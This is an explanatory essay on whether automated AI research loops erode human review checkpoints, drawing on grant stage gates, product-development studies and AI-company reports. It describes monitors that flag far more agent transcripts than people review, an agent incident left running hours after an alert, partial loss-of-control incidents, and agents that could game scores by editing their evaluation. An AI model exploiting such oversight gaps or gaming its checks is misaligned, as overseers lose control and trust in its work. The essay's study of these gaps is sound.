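# Does continuous automated research remove the checkpoints that human oversight depends on?

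## What a checkpoint does

A checkpoint, or gate, is a point where work may not continue until someone with authority has assessed it against criteria. The work between two checkpoints is called a stage. Research has long had checkpoints. Funders assess proposals before paying for the work, ethics boards assess studies before researchers recruit volunteers, and regulators assess a drug's trial results before its maker may sell it.

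AI systems can now run long series of experiments, reading each result and choosing the next test without waiting for a person. Whether this removes the checkpoints where people judge research and can stop it depends on what those checkpoints do. Their role is easiest to see in a project without AI.

### One project from proposal to release

Suppose a team wants to know whether a pattern of brain activity predicts which drug users will become addicted. In the United States, it could apply to the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), under NIH's *Exploratory Clinical Neuroscience Research on Substance Use Disorders (R61/R33 Clinical Trial Optional)*, a funding notice that opened in October 2026. Projects under this notice have a first phase of up to two years to test a risky idea and a second phase of up to three years to build on it.

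If a team applies to NIH by November 2, 2026, a panel of scientists assesses the application in March 2027, an advisory council makes recommendations in May, and the team can start in July at the earliest. Under NIH's *Leveraging Funding Policies Framework*, the institute's director, rather than the panel or council, has the authority to choose what the institute funds. A grants management officer then signs the Notice of Award, and anything the team spends before that is at its own risk. Because the study involves people, an ethics board must also approve it.

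The team first proposes the milestones itself. A milestone is a result that the parties agree on beforehand, and meeting or missing it prompts a review. NIH wants milestones expressed in numbers, such as the share of the variation in behaviour that the brain measure explains, and it withdraws any application that lacks them. If the team wins the award, its lead scientist and NIH staff negotiate a list of milestones for each year.

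For the phase change that comes next, the team submits a package of documents at least 75 days before the second phase would begin. NIDA's *Application Instructions for Phase II Type 4 Transition Applications* list the contents of such a package, including a report on progress against each approved milestone, current ethics approval and a list of personnel. Program and grants staff judge the package and also weigh the original panel's recommendations, the institute's priorities and the money available, so a team can meet every milestone and still lose its funding. NIH expects about half of the projects to advance to the second phase.

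The release of results is less tightly controlled. Researchers decide what to write up, and a journal's editors decide whether to publish it. NIH requires a final report, and for certain clinical trials the law requires a "responsible party" to submit the results to a public registry. These rules require disclosure, but researchers do not need an NIH official to agree that a finding is sound before they release it.

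### Five functions

The phase change is the fullest checkpoint in this story. It does five things:

1. It halts work. The second phase does not start by itself. If the team sends nothing, or the staff never read what it sent, no money arrives.
2. It assembles evidence. Somebody has to write down what happened in the first phase, in a form that a person outside the team can follow.
3. It compares the evidence with criteria. The staff hold the results against milestones that both sides accepted before the results existed.
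4. It releases resources. NIH caps direct costs in the first phase at $500,000 and sets no fixed limit on the second, so the gate can stand in front of the larger sum.
5. It makes a named person responsible. An authorised official submits the package for the team's institution, and an officer signs the award for NIH. If the decision turns out badly, there is someone to ask.

Checkpoints in product development have much the same parts. According to the firm Stage-Gate, at each gate in Robert Cooper's system, a team presents what it learned, and managers judge the project against set criteria and decide whether to continue it and with what resources. The Product Development and Management Association's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* also lists designated gatekeepers among the features of such systems.

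A review can keep some of these functions and lose others, often without changing its name. In one common case, people still gather the evidence and attend the meeting, but the meeting never stops anything. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), in *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'*, wrote that gate meetings at most organisations are little more than reviews of the product's maturity, with limited attention to any decision. This is the judgement of McKinsey consultants, not a measurement. Cooper similarly complains that many projects look good at the beginning and win approval, but when some look worse as information comes in, companies fail to kill them in time.

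A dashboard is less of a checkpoint when nobody has to act on what it shows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported figures on how their AI systems contribute to research, but that neither has proposed a threshold at which those figures would trigger a limit. Without a threshold, no figure counts as a failure, however bad it is.

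Other reviews still halt the work and require a signature, but may not compare the work with a criterion. Anthropic says its AI model Claude "leads" a piece of work when Claude does most of it from a high-level request and a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Conversely, an automated loop that keeps or drops each change to a program according to a score applies its criterion every time, but nobody is answerable for the individual decision.

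### Monitoring, audits and triggered reviews

Monitoring means watching work while it runs. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared standards for drug trials, defines it as overseeing a trial's progress and ensuring that the people running it follow the protocol and the rules. Monitoring stops work only if someone has specified in advance which findings require a stop. Trial protocols do this with stopping rules, which can cover one participant, part of the trial or all of it. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, may also set up an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the data at intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides whether to act on the recommendation.

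Work can continue for hours after a monitoring system raises an alarm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed, involving one of its AI agents (systems that take actions on their own towards a goal). The company's monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours after that. If nobody acts on an alarm, the work continues, whereas a gate holds the work until someone lets it proceed.

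An audit examines work that has already been done. ICH defines it as a systematic and independent examination of activities and records to determine whether people did the work and reported it according to the protocol and the rules. ICH calls a regulator's official review of this sort an inspection. An audit can correct problems or deter future ones, but it comes too late to prevent those it finds.

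An audit can also act as a gate, though. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without having an AI system generate the answers. If they fail, they must stop developing it, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they have repaired the gap in their understanding. The audit is therefore a checkpoint that halts work only for teams that fail it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at a leading AI company that requires people to demonstrate such understanding before they continue.

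A triggered review starts in response to an event, not on a schedule. After a set of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, built to work on its own for very long periods, and rebuilt the safeguards. According to a company statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, monitored use had revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and then restored access. The pause had most of the features of a checkpoint, including a halt, new evidence and new criteria. But unlike a planned gate, a triggered review depends on somebody noticing the trigger.

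### What "continuous" means

Research runs continuously when AI systems propose, run and interpret experiments in a loop that does not wait for a person between rounds. A small public example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent gets one file it may change, one measurable score to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. In the instruction file, which the software vendor Verdent quotes, Karpathy tells the agent not to ask whether it has reached a good stopping point, because "the human might be asleep". People still choose the goal, the score and the limits, and they can read the results in the morning, but the loop removes the wait between experiments. The incentive to remove it is strong, because Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time while waiting for human input, according to an Anthropic figure that Pistillo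 and colleagues cite.

### Three claims

The claim that continuous research removes the checkpoints could mean any of three things. Each needs its own evidence and would call for a different fix.

The first claim is that continuous research has no natural stopping points. The addiction study has to pause when its first grant runs out, and the review takes place then. A loop that runs on a company's own computers may have no such pause, but its designers can build one in. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats the human checkpoint as a standard part of a system built from AI agents, a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission or other input. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes an AI workflow for economic theory with nine quality gates, none of which certifies that the theory is correct. When a gate finds a serious fault, the run pauses with a report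 of the reason and its severity, and the researcher can send the work back a step, edit it, end the run, or override the gate and record why. At another point, the workflow stops until the researcher has chosen the equilibrium concept, the definition of a stable outcome that the theory will use.

Automated research can include stopping points, but it is unclear how many of the systems in use have them, or whether they will last once waiting becomes the slowest part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues found that humans at the leading AI companies still make the most consequential decisions about whether to go ahead or stop, though the researchers expect the companies to start delegating these decisions to AI systems soon.

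The second claim is that the stopping points remain but reviewers can no longer judge what reaches them. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take over their own development, describes researchers who kept their authority while each decision came to depend on a longer chain of agent work than one person can inspect closely. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and they call the difference between the oversight a process needs and what it gets the "oversight gap". Automation can widen this gap, since faster work means more experiments, code and decisions to review in the same week, and people who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs, people freed from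 routine tasks have more time to review, and AI tools can help them do it.

Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to company reports that Pistillo and colleagues collected. These figures don't settle how well a checkpoint works, because a reviewer there judges a result and may not need to read every transcript behind it. A test of the reviewers would be better evidence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. They know of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, similarly treats a person in the loop as one more stage of verification, whose reliability has to be established.

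The third claim is that harm can now occur between stopping points, which could be true even if every gate worked perfectly. A gate before release protects the public as long as the product can do no damage until then, but an AI agent with access to other computers can do damage while its makers are still training or testing it. OpenAI's account of its July 2026 security incident concerns models in training and evaluation, well before any decision to release them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the year's first real-world incidents in which companies partly lost control of their AI systems all came from models in use inside those companies. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that legal rules that apply only at public deployment do not cover such risks.

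This third claim depends on how much unreviewed work has accumulated, meaning output produced since the last work a reviewer judged, and on what the system can reach in the meantime. A loop that edits one file on an isolated machine can run unreviewed overnight and at worst waste a night's work. An agent with internet access may need only a few minutes to do more serious harm.

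## How automated research runs and where people still decide

An automated research loop has eight steps. Someone chooses a problem and sets the score that will count as progress. An AI system then proposes a hypothesis, writes the code, runs the experiment, interprets the result, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. A person can make the decision at any or none of these steps. More unreviewed work accumulates when fewer steps require a person's decision.

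### A loop with no pauses

Karpathy's *AutoResearch Explorer* describes the loop in its simplest form. In his project, autoresearch, an agent tries to improve a small language model, a program that learns to predict text, by rewriting the code that trains it. Karpathy chose both the problem and the score, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The score does not depend on the model's vocabulary, the set of text fragments it works with, so results stay roughly comparable when the agent changes the design, as the website techntrek (2026) explains.

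The project has three main files. A person writes the instructions in `program.md`. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which contains the model and its training code. It may not edit `prepare.py`, which handles the data and the evaluation, or install new software packages. Without these limits, an agent could improve its score by making the test easier.

According to the website vibecodehq, the agent begins by reading the files, checking that the data exist, starting a log and running the unmodified code for a baseline score. It then makes a single change to `train.py`, such as a new architecture or a different training setting, and trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries something else. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

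Interpretation has almost disappeared as a separate step here, because the score determines whether a change helped and nobody has to explain why. According to Verdent, the agent is instructed that a tiny gain is not worth ugly complexity, but that deleting code without losing performance is always a win. The one judgement left is what counts as ugly, and the agent has to make it.

A score from a five-minute training run cannot show whether a change would also help a much larger model that trains for weeks, so someone has to judge that outside the loop.

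### A loop with nine pauses

*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Night Owl Research Agent, a system for spatial data science, the analysis of data tied to places. The system can go from a topic to a finished manuscript, pausing for human input at nine points. It starts by interviewing the researcher about the topic and constraints, and later the researcher picks one of its candidate ideas. It asks before using a login or access key, downloading a very large file, or substituting synthetic data for real data. During review of the results, the researcher can give guidance in each round and must step in if the process gets stuck. Finally, the researcher approves the report of the findings and certain diagrams, and confirms submission.

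Between those pauses, software checks the work. One agent drafts the paper and a separate agent, which cannot see the drafter's reasoning, scores it from 0 to 10 on novelty, rigour, coverage of the literature, clarity and impact. By default, a draft passes if its weighted average is above 7.5 and it reaches a minimum score on each criterion. Another script blocks destructive commands, such as deleting whole folders, before they run.

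Zhou and colleagues recorded what people did in their case studies. In one, NORA compared ways of predicting crime rates across Atlanta, and the researcher intervened seven times. The pause over synthetic data was useful when NORA could not download the police records. NORA reported the gap instead of inventing data, and the researcher supplied the real file. After the first round of review, the researcher chose to reframe the study rather than rescue it. NORA made the remaining decisions, including which statistical models to use and how to fix bugs.

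NORA needed more help with a study of flood risk in North Wildwood, New Jersey, which used old street-view photographs to estimate how high the ground floors of houses stood. The researcher intervened about a dozen times, often outside the planned pauses, for example to point NORA to the right code or to free memory for a failed run. NORA still missed that its map of the town's buildings was substantially incomplete, and the error affected every statistic that followed. The planned pauses over data cover access, file size and fabrication, but not whether a dataset is complete.

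Fixed pauses can therefore protect the decisions that their designers foresaw, but catching other errors depends on someone who knows the field and is paying attention. Zhou and colleagues asked the experts in their evaluation to monitor the whole process, so an ordinary user who looked only when NORA paused might have caught fewer errors.

### What the AI companies report

The largest AI companies have not published their research loops in this detail, but they have released figures on how much of the work their models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

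The gain in useful output is harder to measure. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also too high. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers to such questions.

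A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 automated more of the loop. Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

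share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents had far more working time, since two people on forty-hour weeks would put in 80 hours between them. But extra agent hours are cheap, at about $22.50 each in this project, and the agents could work in parallel.

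People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. It took a test outside this automated loop to show that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A loop can therefore score near the maximum without solving the problem that the score is meant to represent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change in who does the work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

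OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI does say that people still set its priorities, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

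*Atria Dawn* gives a clearer view because its developers asked separately who proposed each option and who chose it. For decisions about methods, the most common pattern was that an AI agent proposed the option and a person selected it (55.4%). People made the final choice on methods in 85.5% of cases, on criteria for accepting the work in 81.9%, and on goals or scope in 93.4%. Agents proposed only 16.9% of the goals. These figures come from the participants, who may have overstated their own part, but people did more than approve the agents' work. They rejected only 1% of the main outputs, but more than half were substantially revised, mostly by the agents after human feedback.

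Agents also did more work for each human prompt. Across 22 participants, the median rose from 11.0 actions per prompt on August 7, 2026, to 28.5 by September 4.

### Choosing the next experiment

Deciding what to try next used to be a large part of a researcher's job, and AI models are now doing more of it. Anthropic tested how well they do it, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best from April 2026.

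The choice of moments favoured the models, because the researchers had gone wrong in all of them. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison shows that models are improving, but not that they generally choose better than researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt among 24 recruited experts on each of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is much stronger evidence that people no longer need to choose each experiment once they have set the task.

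*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement about what to research by measuring how often they agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. Because the benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks for disagreeing with them. Even so, the result gives little support for letting a model choose a research programme alone.

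### Longer tasks, fewer returns

A model that can do longer tasks needs to return to a person less often. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

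A task that takes a person twenty-seven hours fills more than three working days, though a model may finish it much sooner. If a person reviews the work only when the task is done, each review now covers several days' worth of human work instead of an hour's. Even with this horizon, people may still need to check earlier, because a model fails half the tasks of that length and real research often lacks an answer that anyone can check.

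The table matches this evidence to the eight steps. The last column is a judgement about leading AI developers as a group, and practice will differ between teams.

| Step | Autoresearch | NORA | Human decision at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Person | Person gives the topic and picks an idea | Remains |
| Set the score | Person | Default standards, which a person can adjust | Remains |
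| Propose a hypothesis | Agent | Agent proposes | Shrinking |
| Write the code | Agent | Agent | Largely gone |
| Run the experiment | Agent | Agent, with permission for some data | Largely gone, except when a run needs help |
| Interpret the result | Score | AI reviewer, with human guidance | Shrinking |
| Keep or discard | Agent, mainly by the score | AI reviewer, with human guidance | Gone inside scored loops, remains for major results |
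| Start again | Automatic | Automatic between pauses | Gone inside a task, remains for scaling up and release |

### Whether capability sets the pace

Better models may not speed up research as much as these figures suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, human decisions could remain important long after models become able to make them.

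Anthropic's own figures give this view some support. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the company's merged code and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how both can be true. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding were half of the work and became eight times as fast, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic has met this limit because human code review has become a bottleneck there.

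Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November test of six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the organisation. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Physical tests impose another limit. Anthropic points out that no amount of computing can reveal in a week what a drug does over decades of use. *Autonomous Research Agents* found nine systems that automated the full research cycle, but only one had an externally validated check within that cycle. That system, CAMEO, dates from 2020, before agents built on language models, and its check was a physical measurement. Results from physical experiments may still be unreliable. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

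These limits apply less to research on AI itself, where many experiments need only computers. Autoresearch gets an answer in five minutes, and TasteVal shows rapid progress on open-ended tasks. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude did the judging. Scores also rose on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, from 54.8% for Mythos Preview to 62.8% for a newer model kept for internal use, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi. The evidence supports what Kapoor and his co-authors say about the present pace of research better than it supports a lasting gap on open-ended work.

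Organisations can also slow the work deliberately, but limiting one model may not slow research as a whole. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. But increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed.

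When human review is the slowest step, people have a reason to skip it. During the development of Atria Dawn, many researchers ran their agents in modes that did not ask for permission, because waiting for approval would have stalled long runs. By the project's own account, the limits of the agents' authority came from what was convenient rather than from a deliberate decision.

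## What studies of stage gates found

Product developers faced the conflict between speed and review long before AI agents existed. Many companies adopted Stage-Gate, Robert Cooper's system of stages and checkpoints, and researchers have since studied how well it works. Their studies measure commercial or research success, such as sales, new products and publications. None measures safety, so they can show how people behave at gates but not how much harm gates prevent.

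### How managers decide at a gate

A major Stage-Gate project has five stages after the initial search for ideas: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. A gate comes before each stage. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a gate into what the team must deliver, the criteria for judging it, and the decision.

The team knows ahead of time what it has to deliver, which may include market research, test results, a financial analysis and a plan for the next stage. The gatekeepers are senior managers from the departments whose people and money the next stage would use. They judge whether the project is ready to move on and whether the product is still worth developing. They estimate its value using a risk-adjusted financial model together with a scorecard.

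Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, list five possible decisions:

- **Go:** The managers approve the plan, commit the resources and set a date for the next gate.
- **Kill:** All work and spending stop.
- **Hold:** The project passes but has to wait, because the timing is wrong or better projects need the same resources.
- **Recycle:** The project looks promising, but the team's evidence is missing or poor, so it has to try again.
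- **Conditional go:** The project continues on condition that a specified event occurs or the team completes certain tasks.

Cooper compares the system to a poker game in which players bet more as they see more cards. Suppose a product would cost $10 million to develop, has a 30% chance of success and would earn $25 million if it succeeded. A company that developed it straight away would lose $2.5 million on average (0.3 × 25 − 10). Suppose also that a $1 million test could reveal in advance whether the product would succeed. If managers developed it only after a good result, the company would gain $3.5 million on average (0.3 × (25 − 10) − 1). The test is worth its cost only if managers are willing to stop after a bad result, because going ahead regardless would raise the average loss to $3.5 million.

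### A survey of 211 businesses

The best-known favourable evidence is a 2011 survey by the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), a benchmarking organisation, and Cooper's own Product Development Institute. They sent a long questionnaire to APQC members interested in product innovation and to the institute's mailing list. Of the 257 companies that replied, the researchers kept 211 after refining the sample and removing small organisations. Median sales were $1 billion. The researchers also visited five companies that an expert panel had chosen for their superb practices.

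Respondents rated their own business from 0 to 10 on three measures: the profitability of new products relative to research spending, performance against sales targets, and performance against profit targets. Cooper and Edgett counted a business among the best performers if it scored at least 7 on two measures and at least 4 on the third. The worst performers scored 3 or less on at least two measures. Cooper and Edgett then compared how the two groups ran their projects.

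| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, defined development process | 90% | 44.4% |
| Heavy use of that process | 60% | 18.5% |
| Specific criteria for continuing or stopping at each gate | 85% | About 25% |
| Objective decisions based on facts | Just over half | 14.8% |

The differences are large, but they do not show that gates caused the success. A profitable business can more easily afford staff to run its reviews. The same respondents also rated both the process and the results, and some of them managed the process. Anyone who thought well of their company could have rated both more highly. The groups were also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 20 best performers and 27 worst performers, in which case one business would change a best-performer percentage by five points.

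The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Cooper created Stage-Gate, and Edgett was chief executive of Stage-Gate International, which sells services based on it. Trott, Baxter and colleagues write in *The changing context of innovation management* that the method began as a description of what high-performing firms already did. A later survey of high performers was therefore likely to find them doing it.

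The survey is more convincing about the failures of gates, since the researchers had little reason to exaggerate them. In about half of the businesses, gate meetings served mainly as project updates and did not produce decisions. Missing gatekeepers and cancelled meetings were also common in about half. Only 37.3% of respondents said that gatekeepers usually made high-quality contributions. These figures support the McKinsey consultants' complaint about gate meetings.

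Some independent evidence suggests that gates improve the information behind decisions. Leckie and McDonald surveyed 238 small and medium-sized Australian firms for *The interplay between entrepreneurial orientation and control mechanisms on decision-making* (2020). Firms with stage-gate systems processed more information and investigated more before making decisions. This was also a survey, so careful firms may simply have been more likely to adopt gates.

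### Strict gates and novel products

Gates can also get in the way of learning. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used Stage-Gate. They measured how strictly managers applied the gate criteria, how inflexible each project became, how far the team failed to learn, and how the product performed in the market. They tested this causal path:

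strict criteria at every gate → inflexible project → failure to learn → weaker performance of novel products

For example, a team might win approval for a longer-lasting battery and then discover that customers want a lighter one. If every gate tests battery life, changing the design puts the project at risk, so the team keeps to the original plan. This would be less of a problem with a familiar product, because the team would have less to discover.

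The survey results supported each step. Inflexibility also led to more failure to learn when the technology around the firm was changing quickly. Sethi and Iqbal found that conditional approval, which relaxes the gate, did not reduce the harm from strict criteria.

A survey can show that these measures are correlated as the theory predicts, but not which came first. Managers may impose stricter gates on projects that already worry them. The result is also compatible with Cooper and Edgett's, because they compared businesses that had defined criteria with businesses that often lacked them, while Sethi and Iqbal compared stricter gates with looser ones. Cooper and Edgett also report that some firms use fewer stages and more qualitative criteria for their most innovative projects.

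Automated research can have the same problem to a greater degree, because the agent in autoresearch has no authority to replace its score, even if the experiments suggest that the score measures the wrong thing.

### Stages, milestones and feedback in Japan

Most studies treat a stage-gate system as a single practice, but Haneda, Kurihara and Ono (2022) examined some of its parts separately in *The Effect of Staged Project Management on Product Innovation*, a paper for Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

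Haneda and colleagues started from a model by the economist Gustavo Manso, in which the threat of ending a project discourages researchers from slacking but also encourages them to choose safe projects over unfamiliar ones. Feedback doesn't have this drawback, and it should help most with unfamiliar work, where researchers have more to learn from it. The team therefore expected milestones to help with products similar to those already on sale, and feedback to help most with products that no competitor offered.

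In January and February 2020, a questionnaire went to 3,456 Japanese firms that did research and had at least 100 million yen in capital. Replies came from 611 firms, and up to 557 had enough data for the analysis. About 53% managed their research in stages, with an evaluation at each stage that affected whether the project continued. The main outcome was whether a firm had introduced any new or improved product between fiscal years 2016 and 2018. About 55% of firms had done so.

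The table gives the estimated difference, in percentage points, in the probability of introducing each kind of product, adjusted for factors such as firm size, research spending, number of projects and industry. The rows on milestones and feedback compare only the firms that used stages (up to 295 firms).

| Practice | Any new product | New to the market | Similar to competitors' products |
|---|---|---|---|
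| Managing research in stages | +23 | +21 | +20 |
| Setting milestones | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |
| Giving researchers feedback from the evaluation | +17 | +28 | +15 |

Firms with more stages, or shorter ones, were also more likely to introduce new products. The benefit was about the same for products that resembled competitors' products and for those that did not. If stages had merely pushed researchers towards safe projects, it should have appeared mainly in the similar products.

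Haneda and colleagues also matched each firm that used stages with a firm that did not but had a similar estimated probability of doing so. The difference in new products was still 22 points. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, such as the quality of a firm's managers. The survey asked about stages in fiscal 2018, the last of the three years in which it counted new products, so some firms may have introduced the product before they introduced the stages.

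About 78% of firms with stages set milestones, but surprisingly, those firms were no more likely to introduce new products than the rest. The weight managers gave to milestones when deciding whether to continue a project made no difference either.

Milestones may have made no difference because managers seldom acted on them. Among firms that set milestones, 69.0% had ended or suspended at least one project in the previous three years, compared with 65.7% of firms without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about 65 firms had no milestones, compared with about 230 that did. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −10 to +16 percentage points, so milestones could still have had a moderate effect in either direction. The measure is also crude, since a firm that ended one project out of fifty counts the same as a firm that ended half of them.

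The source of the feedback seemed to matter. Firms that included opinions from business units or head office in the early stages were about 13 percentage points more likely to introduce a new product. Late opinions from experts outside the company were associated with fewer products similar to competitors'. Haneda and colleagues suggest that such advice may disrupt a team that has little technical uncertainty left to resolve.

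### Which function helps

Of the five functions of a checkpoint, the Japanese results best support gathering evidence for someone outside the team to assess, provided that the researchers hear the assessment. The results provide no evidence that fixed criteria add to this benefit. They also barely test the value of stopping projects, because firms with and without milestones ended projects at similar rates.

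The study cannot show that companies could keep the feedback and drop the gate, because every firm in the feedback comparison already had evaluations that could end a project. When a decision depends on the evidence, a team may prepare it more carefully and managers may read it more closely. The size of the benefit from feedback is also uncertain, because only about 43 of the firms gave none.

Haneda and colleagues describe two earlier studies that help to separate the effect of feedback from that of the threat of stopping. Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives detailed feedback, with researchers on NIH grants, which had stricter reviews and less feedback. The Howard Hughes researchers produced articles with more impact, but because the grants differed in both strictness and feedback,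 the comparison can't show which mattered. Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the threat on its own in an experiment with a simulated lemonade stand. Participants who would lose the stand if it did badly in the first half were less likely to try a very different strategy.

The evidence of a commercial benefit is therefore weaker for the power to halt work, which matters most for oversight, than for feedback. The power to halt work may also discourage exploration. A company that cares mainly about output could reasonably keep getting feedback from reviewers but no longer let them halt work. That would make sense if a failed product would only lose money, but it would remove the protection if the work itself could be dangerous.

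### Why gates often fail to stop projects

Managers may keep a failing project alive even when a gate gives them the chance to end it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to stop a new product that was failing after its launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing.

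The researchers then tested five ways to reduce the bias. Better information did little, and so did having the executives commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked best, slightly ahead of having the executives commit in advance to a predetermined rule. No method removed the bias completely.

This suggests that more reports and better dashboards may not fix a gate if the same people keep making the decisions. It also casts doubt on criteria that a team writes for itself. The role of NIH staff in the agency's two-phase grants provides some of the independence that worked in the experiments.

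In other experiments, reported in *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) tested 365 people on advertising and product-design decisions and found little evidence of the bias in seven comparisons. However, they were testing for a stronger effect, whether people would rather reinvest in a project that was doing badly than in one that was doing well. A manager could prefer the successful project and still spend too long on the failing one, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

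The bias may be worse for novel products. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to make a decision at each stage of a hypothetical project, which was either innovative or a modest improvement. Managers were more committed to the innovative project, even when it was failing. Strict criteria seem to do the most harm to novel projects, which are also the projects that managers find hardest to stop without such criteria.

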